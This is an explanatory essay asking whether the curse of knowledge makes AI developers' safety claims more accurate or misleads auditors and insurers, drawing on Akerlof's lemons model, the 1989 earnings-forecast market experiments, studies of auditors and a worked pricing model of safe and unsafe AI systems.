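# The Curse of Knowledge in AI Safety Audits and Insurance: Does It Make Safety Claims More Accurate or Mislead Auditors?

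## What do AI developers know that auditors and insurers do not?

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of better-informed people to overestimate how much of their information others share. A lecturer who has worked on a topic for twenty years unintentionally skips a step in an argument because it seems obvious, and the students get lost. In *Information Provision and the Curse of Knowledge*, Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2026) mention the familiar case of academics who struggle to present their research simply, and they cite studies that found the bias in doctors, judges and professional auditors (of company accounts, not of AI).

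Economists took an interest in the curse of knowledge partly because it might make markets work better. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) argued in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* that a seller who wrongly assumes buyers can see a product's defects may price it closer to its true worth. They supported this with experiments in which students traded on forecasts of company earnings. The closest real setting they could name was underwriting, by which they meant investment banks and other experts pricing goods for a less informed public.

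AI safety seems a natural place to test the argument, because the companies that build AI systems know far more about them than the people who check, insure or buy them. The question combines two largely separate literatures, one on the psychology and economics of the curse of knowledge, which goes back to the 1970s, and a much newer one on policy for AI audits and insurance. No known study measures how far AI developers overestimate what an auditor or insurer knows, so any claim about this bias in AI audits is inferred from other settings.

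### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. It defines developers as companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend what an existing model can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples.

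An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's safety claims, which are statements about how dangerous a system is or how well the company controls the risks. For example, the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models before release.

An insurer agrees to pay for specified losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect demand for insurance from AI developers and their customers. Those customers range from banks and hospitals that use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) to software firms that build products on someone else's model. Developers and customers all face losses from damage to their own business and from lawsuits by people the system harmed.

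Most of the insurance that Trout and colleagues discuss is for AI developers' customers, which widens the information gap. A bank that applies for cover knows how it uses an agent, but it may know little about the underlying model, which comes from one of three providers in over 80% of deployments. The insurer then has to learn about the model from an applicant that did not develop it.

### What the developer knows

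Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, listed the background information that they thought auditors should get: methods, code, documentation, training data, details of deployment and findings from internal tests. The list doubles as an inventory of what developers hold. How much of it an auditor sees varies from one contract to the next. For judging safety, these items seem to matter most:

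- Unpublished test results. Developers test their own systems and choose what to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or shows whether its conclusions hold in other settings and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.
- How hard the testers tried. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack when a tester asks once may comply after a skilled tester has rephrased the request fifty times. Further training can also bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. "We found no dangerous ability" therefore means little to a reader who does not know the testers' skill, methods and hours.
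- Training history. If the test questions were in the training data, a good score may only show memorisation. The developer can check this, while an outsider without the data mostly cannot.
- Incidents inside the company. Some systems run only in-house, or go to selected customers with fewer guardrails, and tests of the public product never touch them. Brundage and colleagues take from aviation and similar industries the lesson that near misses are often early warnings of failure. With an internal system, the developer's staff may be the only people who see the near miss.
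- The state of the safeguards. An auditor who can only send in questions and read the answers cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. Secrecy here is not always suspicious, because a detailed description of a safeguard can help an attacker to break it.

Developers hold more of the evidence than auditors and insurers, but that does not mean they know the true risk. Brundage and colleagues say that developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems, and that commercial deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. These gaps limit how much the curse of knowledge could help anyone, because people can only overestimate how widely others share a fact if they know it themselves. If nobody at the company has noticed a flaw, the bias cannot lower the price to account for it. The same may be true if the testers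 know about a flaw but the sales staff do not.

### Lemons

In economics, an information asymmetry is a situation in which one side of a deal knows more than the other. Suppose a developer's staff have seen a model give usable help in a hacking exercise, but the insurer of a company that uses the model does not know this. The insurer would probably charge more if it did.

The classic account of the damage this can do is Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a "lemon" being American slang for a bad car. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its literature. The argument takes only a few steps:

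1. Used cars vary in quality, spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, x. A buyer values the same car at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.
2. Owners know the quality of their own cars. Buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so all cars sell at one price, p.
3. At that price, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality on sale is therefore p/2.
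4. To a buyer, the average car on sale is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than the price, so nobody buys.

Cutting the price does not help, because the owners of the better cars stop selling. At a price of 1, the average car on sale is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At a price of 0.75, it is worth about 0.56. At any price above zero, the average car is worth less to buyers than they would pay for it, so no cars are sold, although every car had a buyer who would have paid more than the owner wanted. Akerlof also worked out the case in which both sides are equally ignorant of each car's quality. Trade goes ahead in that case, which shows that the market fails because of the difference in knowledge rather than ignorance itself.

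This is called adverse selection, in which better products or lower-risk customers leave a market because its prices reflect only average quality. Akerlof applied it to health insurance for people over 65. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out, the remaining customers cost more to insure, and premiums have to rise again. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 and 31% of those over 65. Akerlof said only that these figures do not contradict the theory. That is about as much as they can show, since many Americans got their insurance through an employer and would have lost it on retirement anyway.

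Trout and colleagues imagine two AI voice agents that give financial advice. They look alike from outside, but only one has robust output filters and human oversight. If an insurer charges both companies the same premium, the careful one overpays and has a reason to leave the insurance market. Safeguards do seem to differ this much in practice. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several models of similar ability and age, the results varied dramatically, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safeguards. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger among developers, where a careful company has higher costs than a less cautious one that can make similar claims. These are theoretical predictions, not measurements of who has left the market.

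Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises after the deal. A party that no longer bears the cost of a risk takes less care, and the other side cannot fully observe this. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) includes a simple model of this for AI agents. A provider that has to pay for accidents weighs its safety spending against the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss at that level of spending multiplied by the loss's expected size. If insurance covers everything and the provider has no liability left, the provider considers only the cost of safety and spends less on it than would be best for society. The proposed remedy is to have the provider pay part of any loss.

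### Why safety is harder to judge than a car

In Akerlof's used-car market, owners know the quality of their cars because they have driven them. Buyers learn it too after some months of driving, and several of the remedies Akerlof describes rely on this. A guarantee pays out when a defect appears, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying that brand again.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that users often cannot verify the quality of an AI system either before or after using it. Their experiment dealt with accuracy, but safety is probably even harder to verify because the harms that matter most are rare. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first will get through ten years without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and the second about 99% of the time. A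 customer who has gone ten years without a catastrophe has therefore learned almost nothing about which of the two systems they own.

Counting smaller incidents is not a reliable way to judge the risk of very large losses. Trout and colleagues report an estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer that looked only at frequency would think the risk was shrinking, and could lose a lot of money if its losses come mainly from a few very large claims.

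Unlike a used car, an AI product keeps changing after the sale because developers update the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The victims of an AI failure may also be people who never bought the product, so they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere. And a guarantee is worth little if the guarantor cannot pay. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes that cost more than $50 billion.

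### Pricing a safety claim

Safety is rarely priced on its own, so "pricing a safety claim" here means setting any term that depends on believed safety, such as a product's price, an insurance premium or the strength of the developer's claim. The strength of a claim is the least like a price, but it works in a similar way. "Our testers found no sign that the model can help to make a weapon" is a weaker claim than "the model cannot help to make a weapon". If the evidence supports only the weaker claim, outsiders who accept the stronger one trust it too much, much as a buyer can overpay. The argument of Camerer and colleagues is about terms set by the better-informed side. The developer does choose its own wording and product prices, but the insurer, who knows less, normally sets the premium.

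The more hopeful of two rival views is that the curse of knowledge makes prices and claims track real safety. A developer who assumes that outsiders can more or less tell how its tests went will claim less and charge less after bad results, and claim more and charge more after good ones. Outsiders could then learn something about safety from the claim without seeing the tests. Similarly, the seller of a lemon in Camerer and colleagues lowers the price to reflect defects that the buyer cannot observe.

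The other answer is that the bias leaves auditors with too little information and false confidence. Camerer and colleagues also say in their conclusion that the bias makes expertise seem more widely shared than it is, which reduces the apparent need to pass it on. A developer's staff might not report that the tests for dangerous abilities lasted only two days, because everyone they work with knows it. The auditor reads a clean result and has no particular reason to ask. Auditors may be biased too. The economic model in *Projection Equilibrium*, in which people exaggerate how far others share their information, predicts that when an adviser tries to persuade them, they believe favourable reports more than the adviser's known incentives justify.

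Theory does not settle whether the curse of knowledge makes safety claims more accurate or misleads auditors. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, a company founder decides whether to pay for a disclosure to an investor. The bias reduces disclosure when the founder's private knowledge is what the investor wants to know. It increases disclosure when that knowledge only helps interpret the disclosed figures, because the founder then overestimates how much the investor will learn from them. The bias could also do both to the same developer's claims, since a developer might word its claims modestly and still explain too little. The effect on an auditor would then depend largely on whether the auditor can infer from the wording what the missing evidence would have shown.

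Self-interest makes all of this harder to observe. Erlei and colleagues note that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. When a caveat is missing, an auditor can't tell from the document whether the staff thought it obvious or hoped nobody would ask.

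## What did the 1989 experiments on the curse of knowledge find?

Before 1989, all the evidence for the curse of knowledge came from psychologists' studies of individual judgement. Camerer and colleagues expected economists to doubt that the bias mattered in markets, where people might think harder because money was at stake, or might learn from their mistakes, which the earlier studies had given them no chance to do. Even if most people stayed biased, the few who did not might trade more and so set the price. The 1989 experiments tested whether pay, feedback or trading would remove the bias.

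### The bias weight

Suppose a developer's internal tests point to an 8% chance of a serious failure in the coming year, while an auditor who has only the public documents would say 2%. The developer's staff have to guess what the auditor will say. Camerer and colleagues model a guess of this kind as a weighted average:

forecast of the other's judgement = w × own informed estimate + (1 − w) × uninformed estimate

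In their notation this is E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = wE(X|I₁) + (1 − w)E(X|I₀), where X is the quantity being estimated, I₀ is what the less-informed person knows, and I₁ is that plus additional information. The bias weight, w, normally lies between 0 and 1. If w is 0, the staff guess 2%, which is correct. If w is 0.5, they guess 5%. If w is 1, they guess 8%, as though the auditor had read the test results. An experimenter who knows both estimates can calculate a person's w from their guess.

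The law of iterated expectations, a rule of probability theory, implies that w should be 0. The auditor's 2% depends only on the public documents, which the developer's staff have also read. In principle, the staff can work out what those documents alone would suggest. Their test results don't help them predict the auditor's answer.

This holds only if the better-informed side knows everything the other side knows. An auditor who has tested ten rival systems may know things the developer does not. The developer could then misjudge the auditor for reasons other than the curse of knowledge.

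### Trading on other people's forecasts

The experiments began with 51 students at the Wharton business school, who predicted the 1980 earnings per share of eight real but little-known companies. For each company, these forecasters had its earnings through the 1970s and a report by Value Line, an investment research firm. They earned $1 for each prediction within 10% of the actual figure.

Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They then traded an asset for each company that paid a dividend equal to the forecasters' average prediction. The traders knew this rule but not the average itself. If the forecasters had predicted $1.27 on average, the asset was worth $1.27, whatever the company earned. The actual earnings were no use to the traders, and anyone who let them influence a bid risked losing money.

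Each market had two trading periods of a few minutes, in which traders shouted bids and offers. They could sell assets they did not own, so a trader who thought the price was too high could bet against it. Before, between and after the periods, each trader wrote down a guess at the forecasters' average prediction and earned 25 cents if the guess was within 10%.

For comparison, MBA students at the University of Chicago made the same guesses without trading. Nineteen were only paid for accuracy, while another 13 were paid for accuracy and also learned the right answer after each guess. Another 31 Chicago students guessed the forecasters' predictions without knowing the actual earnings, and their guesses were scattered randomly around what the forecasters had predicted. This is good evidence that the other students' errors came from knowing the earnings, not from a general difficulty in guessing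 what strangers think.

One of the companies, the energy and chemicals firm Diamond Shamrock, shows how the extra knowledge might affect a trader's judgment. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The Value Line report mentioned, among many other things, that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. A trader who knows the $3.66 figure may think that any careful reader would add the 30 cents back and expect about $3.67. But the 30 cents stands out only because it explains a result the trader has already seen. Similarly, a developer's staff who know that a filter failed may mistake a vague sentence in a safety report about the limits of filtering for a clear warning.

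### Prices between the two benchmarks

Prices settled between the forecasters' average prediction (w = 0) and the actual earnings (w = 1), and Camerer and colleagues statistically rejected both extremes. Actual earnings were above the prediction for some companies and below it for others, so the traders' caution about risk cannot explain the pattern.

Paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias. Feedback made no measurable difference, though the test of feedback was small, with 13 people and eight companies. Trading did seem to help. After the second trading period, the traders' guesses were about half as biased as those of the Chicago students. Prices were also less biased in the second period than in the first in 11 of the 13 cases that Camerer and colleagues could compare.

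Camerer and colleagues explain the halving of the bias by saying that less biased traders were more active. When the traders ranked themselves against each other afterwards, the less biased ones seemed fairly aware that they were less biased. Traders with less bias than the median made about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances, against the 50% expected if bias made no difference. Camerer and colleagues call this effect small, and it seems a rather weak explanation for a halving of the bias. The comparison is also weaker because the traders and non-traders came from different universities, and because the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

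Even if trading halves the bias, this may not help much with safety claims. The correction came from several people bidding in public for the same asset. A team drafting a safety report inside a company has no similar bidding process, so the larger bias of the Chicago students is probably the better guide to how the team would behave.

### The underwriting argument

Camerer and colleagues compared their traders to investment banks that underwrite a share issue. Such a bank knows more than the public prospectus contains, and has to ignore the extra information to price the shares for profit. The researchers thought the same applied to experts who taste wines, shop buyers who watch clothes being modelled, and cinema owners who see films before release.

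In an invented example, a merchant has tasted two wines that look the same to the public. One is worth $30 to anyone who knows its taste, and the other is worth $10. The public would pay $20 for either.

1. A merchant who wants the most profit should ignore the tasting and charge $20 for both.
2. A merchant with a bias weight of 0.5 assumes that the public can partly taste the difference, and expects it to pay $25 for the good wine and $15 for the bad one.
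3. If the merchant charges those prices, the good wine is too expensive for maximum profit and the bad wine too cheap.
4. The prices now reflect a quality that buyers cannot observe. They are closer to $30 and $10, the prices in the full-information outcome, in which buyers know what the merchant knows.

Camerer and colleagues infer that the merchant's mistake may raise social welfare, because it undoes some of the harm that unequal information causes.

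This is easier to accept for the bad wine, because its buyers pay $15 instead of $20 for something worth $10 and so overpay by less. The good wine is a harder case because, at $25, it costs more than the public would pay on its own information. It may go unsold unless buyers take the high price as a sign of quality. Camerer and colleagues do not work out which would happen, and economists built formal models of the problem only later.

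The 1989 paper's most direct support for the curse of knowledge comes from earlier bargaining experiments in which one person knew how much money there was to divide and the other did not. To take full advantage of knowing the amount, the informed person should make the same offer whatever it is. In practice, informed people offered more when there was more to divide. That fits the curse of knowledge, but it would also fit a wish to be fair.

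### What the experiments left out

The experiments tested whether private knowledge affects prices when it should not. They did not test the underwriting argument, because no trader sold anything to an uninformed buyer. The forecasters had made their predictions two months earlier, and the traders dealt only with each other. The traders also had no opportunity to misstate quality, because they had all read the same report.

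Camerer and colleagues did not measure welfare either, and their market was badly suited to showing a welfare gain. Each asset paid the same dividend to whoever held it, so a wrong price mostly moved money from one trader to another. In Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, every sale that falls through reduces total welfare.

An AI developer, unlike these traders, deals with less-informed people and can choose what to tell them. The 1989 results are a reason to expect its staff to overestimate what outsiders know, even when they would profit from guessing accurately. The results are not evidence that this mistake will make the developer's safety claims more accurate.

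### Paying for knowledge that hurts

The traders in the 1989 experiments could not choose whether to learn the actual earnings. If people realised that such knowledge makes their forecasts worse, they could avoid it or leave the forecasting to someone else. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, tested whether people realise this.

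In the first of the three experiments, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle within ten minutes and 99 others predicted how long one of them would take. Predictors earned one cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if the prediction was longer than the actual time. This was meant to imitate a company that wants to improve an invention for as long as possible before a rival launches first. Predictors who had seen the solution expected the solver to take 216 seconds on average, and those who had not expected 281. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, even though those who never finished were counted as taking only ten minutes. Both groups of predictors underestimated the time, but those who had seen the solution underestimated it by more and earned less ($1.46 against $1.77).

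Another 53 students then chose which kind of predictor their own pay would depend on, and 62% chose one who knew the solution. With so few students, that majority could be due to chance. The students' estimates of each kind of predictor's earnings are stronger evidence, because on average they expected those who knew the solution to earn significantly more.

The second experiment used pairs of nearly identical pictures that alternated on a screen. Only 20% of students spotted the difference unaided. When students did not have the answer, they guessed that 30% of their classmates would spot the difference. For a pair whose answer the experimenters had given them, the same students guessed 58%. When learning the answer cost 50 cents, 19 of 66 students paid, and none of them then guessed accurately enough to earn anything. A reviewer pointed out that the fee may have misled some of them, because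 a price suggests that the information is worth having.

Feedback helped a little in the last experiment, in which 59 students repeatedly chose whose guesses to rely on. After the third round, they began to see how many people had actually spotted the difference. The share who paid extra for a guesser who knew the answer fell from 32% in the third round to 19% in the sixth. This does not contradict the 1989 finding on feedback, because the two tasks were different. The Chicago students had to correct their own guesses, while these students only had to learn whose guesses to avoid, which is probably easier.

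Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. Their puzzles needed an insight that looks obvious afterwards. Trivia questions often have the opposite effect, because someone who learns a surprising answer can infer that few people will know it. Flaws in AI systems may differ in the same way. A developer might overestimate how easily an auditor would find a trick that looks simple once explained, but not a failure that surprised the system's own engineers.

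They also cite a study in which experts were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to learn to use a telephone headset. If this carries over to AI, the engineer who knows a system best may not be the best person to write its documentation for auditors.

### Professional auditors

Students in a laboratory may be more prone to the curse of knowledge than professionals. Kennedy's *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, which won a dissertation prize in 1993, tested for the bias in auditors of company accounts as well as MBA students. Kennedy examined whether accountability, or having to justify one's judgements to others, would correct it.

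Kennedy expected accountability to make people try harder, and so to reduce biases that come from lack of effort, such as recency, the habit of giving too much weight to the latest evidence. Kennedy did not expect it to reduce the curse of knowledge, because trying harder does not change what people know. As predicted, accountability eliminated recency among the MBA students (the auditors showed none to begin with) but did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

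Kennedy later found that having people explain why a particular outcome might not occur did work. A developer could similarly ask its staff to write down how a competent auditor might miss a flaw the staff know about, though nobody seems to have tested this.

More recent evidence also suggests that professional training does not eliminate the bias. Anderson (2014), in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings*, gave 114 auditors the file of a troubled chemical company and asked how likely it was to survive another year. Auditors who weren't told the outcome gave an average estimate of 61%. The average was 54% among those told that the company went bankrupt and 67% among those told that it survived, although both groups were instructed to ignore the outcome. Neither group's difference from the auditors who weren't told the outcome quite reached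 the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference of almost 13 points between the two informed groups is hard to attribute to chance.

Experience may still help with some tasks. *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* (Reeve, Holmes and colleagues, 2001) found that relevant experience reduced the bias when auditors evaluated a company's internal controls. All the auditors worked in the Sydney office of one firm, so it is unclear how far this finding generalises.

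The auditors in these studies knew the outcome and had to judge as if they did not. The closest parallel in AI is the developer's own safety staff.

### How large is the bias?

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge is an extreme case, a 1990 experiment by Newton in which people tapped out the rhythm of famous songs. The online textbook chapter *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge* reports that the tappers expected listeners to recognise half of the songs, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

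Other effects are much smaller, and one well-known result shrank when other researchers repeated the experiment. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, told students about a girl, Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Without Vicki knowing, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Students who knew that the violin was now in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34%, while students who knew only that it had moved put it at 23%. The gap is about 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary).

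In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran the test seven times with 3,074 people in total and estimated the effect size at 0.20. With an effect that small, a person who knows where the violin is would give a higher answer than a person who doesn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in a purple container also gave the red one higher ratings, which knowledge of the true location cannot explain. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that such a small effect matters much in real life.

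In three later experiments with 1,308 people, reported in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) found an effect between the earlier results. It was 0.31, or 0.39 when calculated from the unadjusted ratings, as in the earlier studies. They found no clear sign that the bias was weaker when the character who had been out of the room was a dog.

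The published averages allow a similar calculation for some of the other experiments:

| Experiment | What the informed people knew | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, pictures | The difference between the pictures | 0.96 |
| Birch and Bloom | Where the violin was | 0.47 |
| Loewenstein and colleagues, puzzles | The solution | 0.43 |
| Anderson, auditors | That the company had failed | 0.37 |
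| Farrar and Ostojić | Where the ball was | 0.31 |
| Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt | Where the violin was | 0.20 |

The bias appears in all of these experiments, but its size varies almost fivefold. It is largest for the pictures, where the answer is very hard to find but obvious once you know it. There is no good reason to apply any of these figures, or the "about half" from the 1989 markets, to AI developers.

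The cause of the bias is also uncertain, which matters for the underwriting argument. The formula for w treats a bad forecast as one that the forecaster's own knowledge has pulled towards the truth. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, had people study trivia questions and estimate how many novices would know the answers. As people studied, their own experience became a worse guide to what novices know, and they relied on it less. Making them rely on it even less did not improve their estimates. Tullis and Feder conclude that people who have learned something lack good clues about what others know, not that they rely too much on their own experience.

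If that is also true of sellers, some of their pricing errors may be random. Prices only reveal hidden quality if the errors lean towards the truth, as they did in the 1989 markets. A seller who has lost track of what buyers know could set the price too high or too low whether the product is good or bad, and buyers would learn little from it.

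## When can a seller's bias make a market more efficient?

The wine example left open whether anyone would buy the good wine at the biased merchant's higher price. In Akerlof's market the better goods already fail to sell, so a bias that raises their price could easily make the market less efficient.

Economists call a market efficient if every sale that would benefit both sides takes place. The price determines how the two sides split the gain from a sale, but it doesn't change the total. A seller's bias therefore makes a market more efficient only if it leads to such sales that would not otherwise happen.

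### An example with two kinds of AI system

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI systems on a market are safe, half are unsafe, and only the sellers know which are which. A safe system is worth 100 to a buyer, and its seller will accept no less than 80. An unsafe system is worth 40 to a buyer, and its seller will accept no less than 20. Either sale would create a gain of 20.

If nobody is biased, a buyer who cannot tell the systems apart values each at 70, the average of 100 and 40, and offers at most that. Sellers of safe systems need at least 80, so they leave the market. Only unsafe systems are sold, an outcome called adverse selection.

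If every seller has a bias weight of 0.5, then by the 1989 formula the seller of a safe system thinks buyers value it at 85, halfway between 70 and 100, and asks that price. The seller of an unsafe system thinks buyers value it at 55, halfway between 70 and 40, and asks that. The prices now reflect quality, as Camerer and colleagues predicted. Whether more systems are sold depends on the buyers.

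Some buyers may ignore what a price reveals and keep valuing every system at 70. They refuse to pay 85, so the safe systems still do not sell. They pay 55 for unsafe systems worth 40. The bias helps these buyers a little, because an unbiased seller would have charged them 70 for the same system. But that only moves money from sellers to buyers. The same systems sell as before, so the market is no more efficient.

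Other buyers may infer quality from the price. They conclude that a system priced at 85 is safe, and buy it because it is worth 100 to them. They also conclude that a system priced at 55 is unsafe, and will pay at most 40, which its seller will accept. Both kinds of system now sell, as they would if buyers had full information.

The bias restores the lost sales by leading the seller of a safe system to ask for more. The seller of an unsafe system asks for less, but this adds no sales because that system would have sold anyway. A seller of a safe system expects buyers to pay 70 + 30w, which reaches the minimum of 80 only if the bias w is at least one third. A seller with a weaker bias stays out of the market, as an unbiased seller does.

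### Buyers who learn something from a price, but not enough

Real buyers probably fall between these two extremes. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. The title refers to the winner's curse, not the curse of knowledge. The winner of an auction tends to overpay because winning means the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

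They measure the mistake with a number, χ (the Greek letter chi), between 0 and 1. A buyer with χ = 0 infers everything a price reveals, and a buyer with χ = 1 infers nothing. In their example, a car costs $1,000 and is equally likely to be good or a lemon. A good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller, while a lemon is worth nothing to either. The seller will accept $1,000 only for a lemon, so a sensible buyer refuses, but a buyer whose χ is above two thirds buys the car.

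Eyster and Rabin point out that the same mistake can also prevent good trades. A buyer who doesn't appreciate that sellers of good items ask high prices will be too reluctant to pay those prices.

For the two AI systems, their formula means that a buyer who sees the higher price values the system at 100 − 30χ. The seller asks 70 + 30w, so the sale goes through only if w + χ is at most 1. The seller's bias, w, must also be at least one third, so it can bring back the safe systems only if it lies between one third and 1 − χ. If χ is above two thirds, no level of seller bias can bring them back.

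This means a stronger bias is not always better. A seller with w = 0.9 asks 97 for the safe system, and a buyer who is even slightly unsure what the price means will refuse. The argument therefore relies on a rather odd combination of sellers who are quite bad at imagining what buyers know and buyers who are fairly good at working out what sellers know. Eyster and Rabin found that values of χ up to 0.6 fitted nearly all the experiments they analysed better than zero did, so it is not safe to assume that buyers are this good.

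### Sellers who are not biased

An unbiased seller of an unsafe system will notice that buyers pay 85 for any system priced at 85. By charging 85 too, the seller makes 65 more than the minimum of 20, instead of 20 more than it.

The market can still work if some sellers of unsafe systems copy the price of 85 asked for safe ones. If a share u of them do, the average system at that price is worth (100 + 40u) / (1 + u) to a buyer. This value is 100 when nobody copies and falls to 85 when u is one third. If more than a third copy, buyers do better to refuse, and the safe systems become hard to sell again. Sellers of safe systems could cut their price to 80, their minimum, but the market would still break down if more than half of the sellers of unsafe systems copied that price.

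So at a price of 85, the bias has to affect at least two thirds of the people who would profit most from getting rid of it. They also get a strong hint that they are making a mistake, because buyers refuse their price of 55 while a competitor with an equally unsafe system gets 85. The students in the 1989 experiments learned little from feedback, but they never saw anyone else make money by avoiding their mistake.

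### When the market already works

In the example so far, safe systems have left the market. Suppose instead that the seller of a safe system will accept 60. Unbiased sellers can now sell everything at 70. Buyers underpay for safe systems and overpay for unsafe ones, but every sale that should happen does.

Here, bias can reduce the total gains from trade but not increase them. With w = 0.5, sellers again ask 85 and 55. Buyers who ignore what prices reveal refuse the safe systems, which they would have bought at 70. Buyers who infer quality from prices still buy everything, so the bias changes how the gains are split but not their total.

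The table shows the total gain from one safe and one unsafe system in each case.

| Safe seller's minimum | Sellers | Buyers | What sells | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Unbiased | Either kind | Unsafe only | 20 |
| 80 | Biased | Ignore what prices reveal | Unsafe only | 20 |
| 80 | Biased | Infer quality from prices | Both | 40 |
| 60 | Unbiased | Either kind | Both | 60 |
| 60 | Biased | Ignore what prices reveal | Unsafe only | 20 |
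| 60 | Biased | Infer quality from prices | Both | 60 |

The bias helps in one of the four cases with biased sellers, and the largest loss is twice the gain in that case. The sizes of the gain and loss mean little because they depend on the chosen numbers. More generally, the bias can help only where adverse selection has already driven out good products.

### Projection equilibrium

The sellers in this example follow a formula and don't consider how buyers will react to a price. *Projection Equilibrium*, by the economist Kristóf Madarász, models sellers who do. It starts from the usual assumption in game theory that each player does the best they can given correct expectations of how the others behave. The one change is that each player wrongly believes there is some probability, w, that the opponent has seen the player's private information and is making the best possible use of it. A card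 player with w = 0.3 plays as though there were a 30% chance that the opponent had looked at her hand and a 70% chance that the opponent will behave as the real one does.

The model has two versions, which differ in what players think about each other's bias. In the private version, the card player assumes her opponent doesn't know that she fears a leak. In the public version, players anticipate each other's bias. This is the paper's main version and the basis for its pricing result.

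One of the paper's illustrations is the D-Day landings. An attacker chooses whether to land at Calais or Normandy, and a defender chooses which to guard. Only the defender knows whether Calais is weak. An unbiased defender guards Normandy when Calais is weak and Calais when it is strong, and wins half the time. A fully biased defender assumes that the attacker also knows when Calais is weak and will land there, so he guards Calais when it is hardest to hold and wins less than half the time. He would do better not knowing about the weakness. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the bias does not change their combined payoff. Trade is different because a sale can leave both sides better off.

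The bias weight means something slightly different in Madarász's model than in the 1989 formula. In the formula, a seller with w = 0.5 thinks that every buyer half knows the quality. In Madarász's model, the seller thinks there is an equal chance that the buyer knows it completely or not at all. The average forecast is the same, but the best price differs. A seller who thinks that a buyer values a safe system at either 100 or 70 has no reason to ask 85, because an uninformed buyer would refuse and an informed one would pay 100.

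### Sellers who asked for exactly what the buyer would get

The 1989 experiments did not test how informed sellers set prices for uninformed buyers, but an earlier experiment gives some evidence. In *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, Samuelson and Bazerman (1984) had people negotiate over the sale of a company. In one version, the company's value to its owner was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and it was always worth 30 more to the buyer. Both sides knew this, but only the owner knew the actual value. One side named a single price, and the other accepted or refused.

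According to the summary of the results in *Projection Equilibrium*, when owners named the price, half asked for exactly what the company was worth to the buyer. For example, such an owner whose company was worth 20 to keep would ask 50. Most of the others asked for something between their own value and the buyer's. Buyers almost always accepted these prices, so owners could have charged more.

This looks a lot like the curse of knowledge. An owner who thinks the buyer can see the company's value has no reason to ask for more than it is worth. Samuelson and Bazerman proposed a similar idea before the model existed. Their "naive" hypothesis was that negotiators simplify a complicated decision by acting as if the other side has the same information, even when told otherwise.

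Generosity is a poor explanation, because a price equal to the buyer's full value leaves the buyer with no gain. A later version of *Projection Equilibrium* describes the behaviour as "non-altruistic truth-telling". Scruples are harder to rule out, because a seller who drives a hard bargain but won't cheat anyone would also ask for exactly what the company is worth.

The prices also help distinguish between the two meanings of w. If owners had followed the 1989 formula with w = 0.5, an owner whose company was worth nothing to them would have asked 55 for it, though it was worth only 30 to the buyer. Every owner who valued their company at less than 50 would have asked more than it was worth to the buyer. Few did, which fits the all-or-nothing belief in Madarász's model better than a partial blend.

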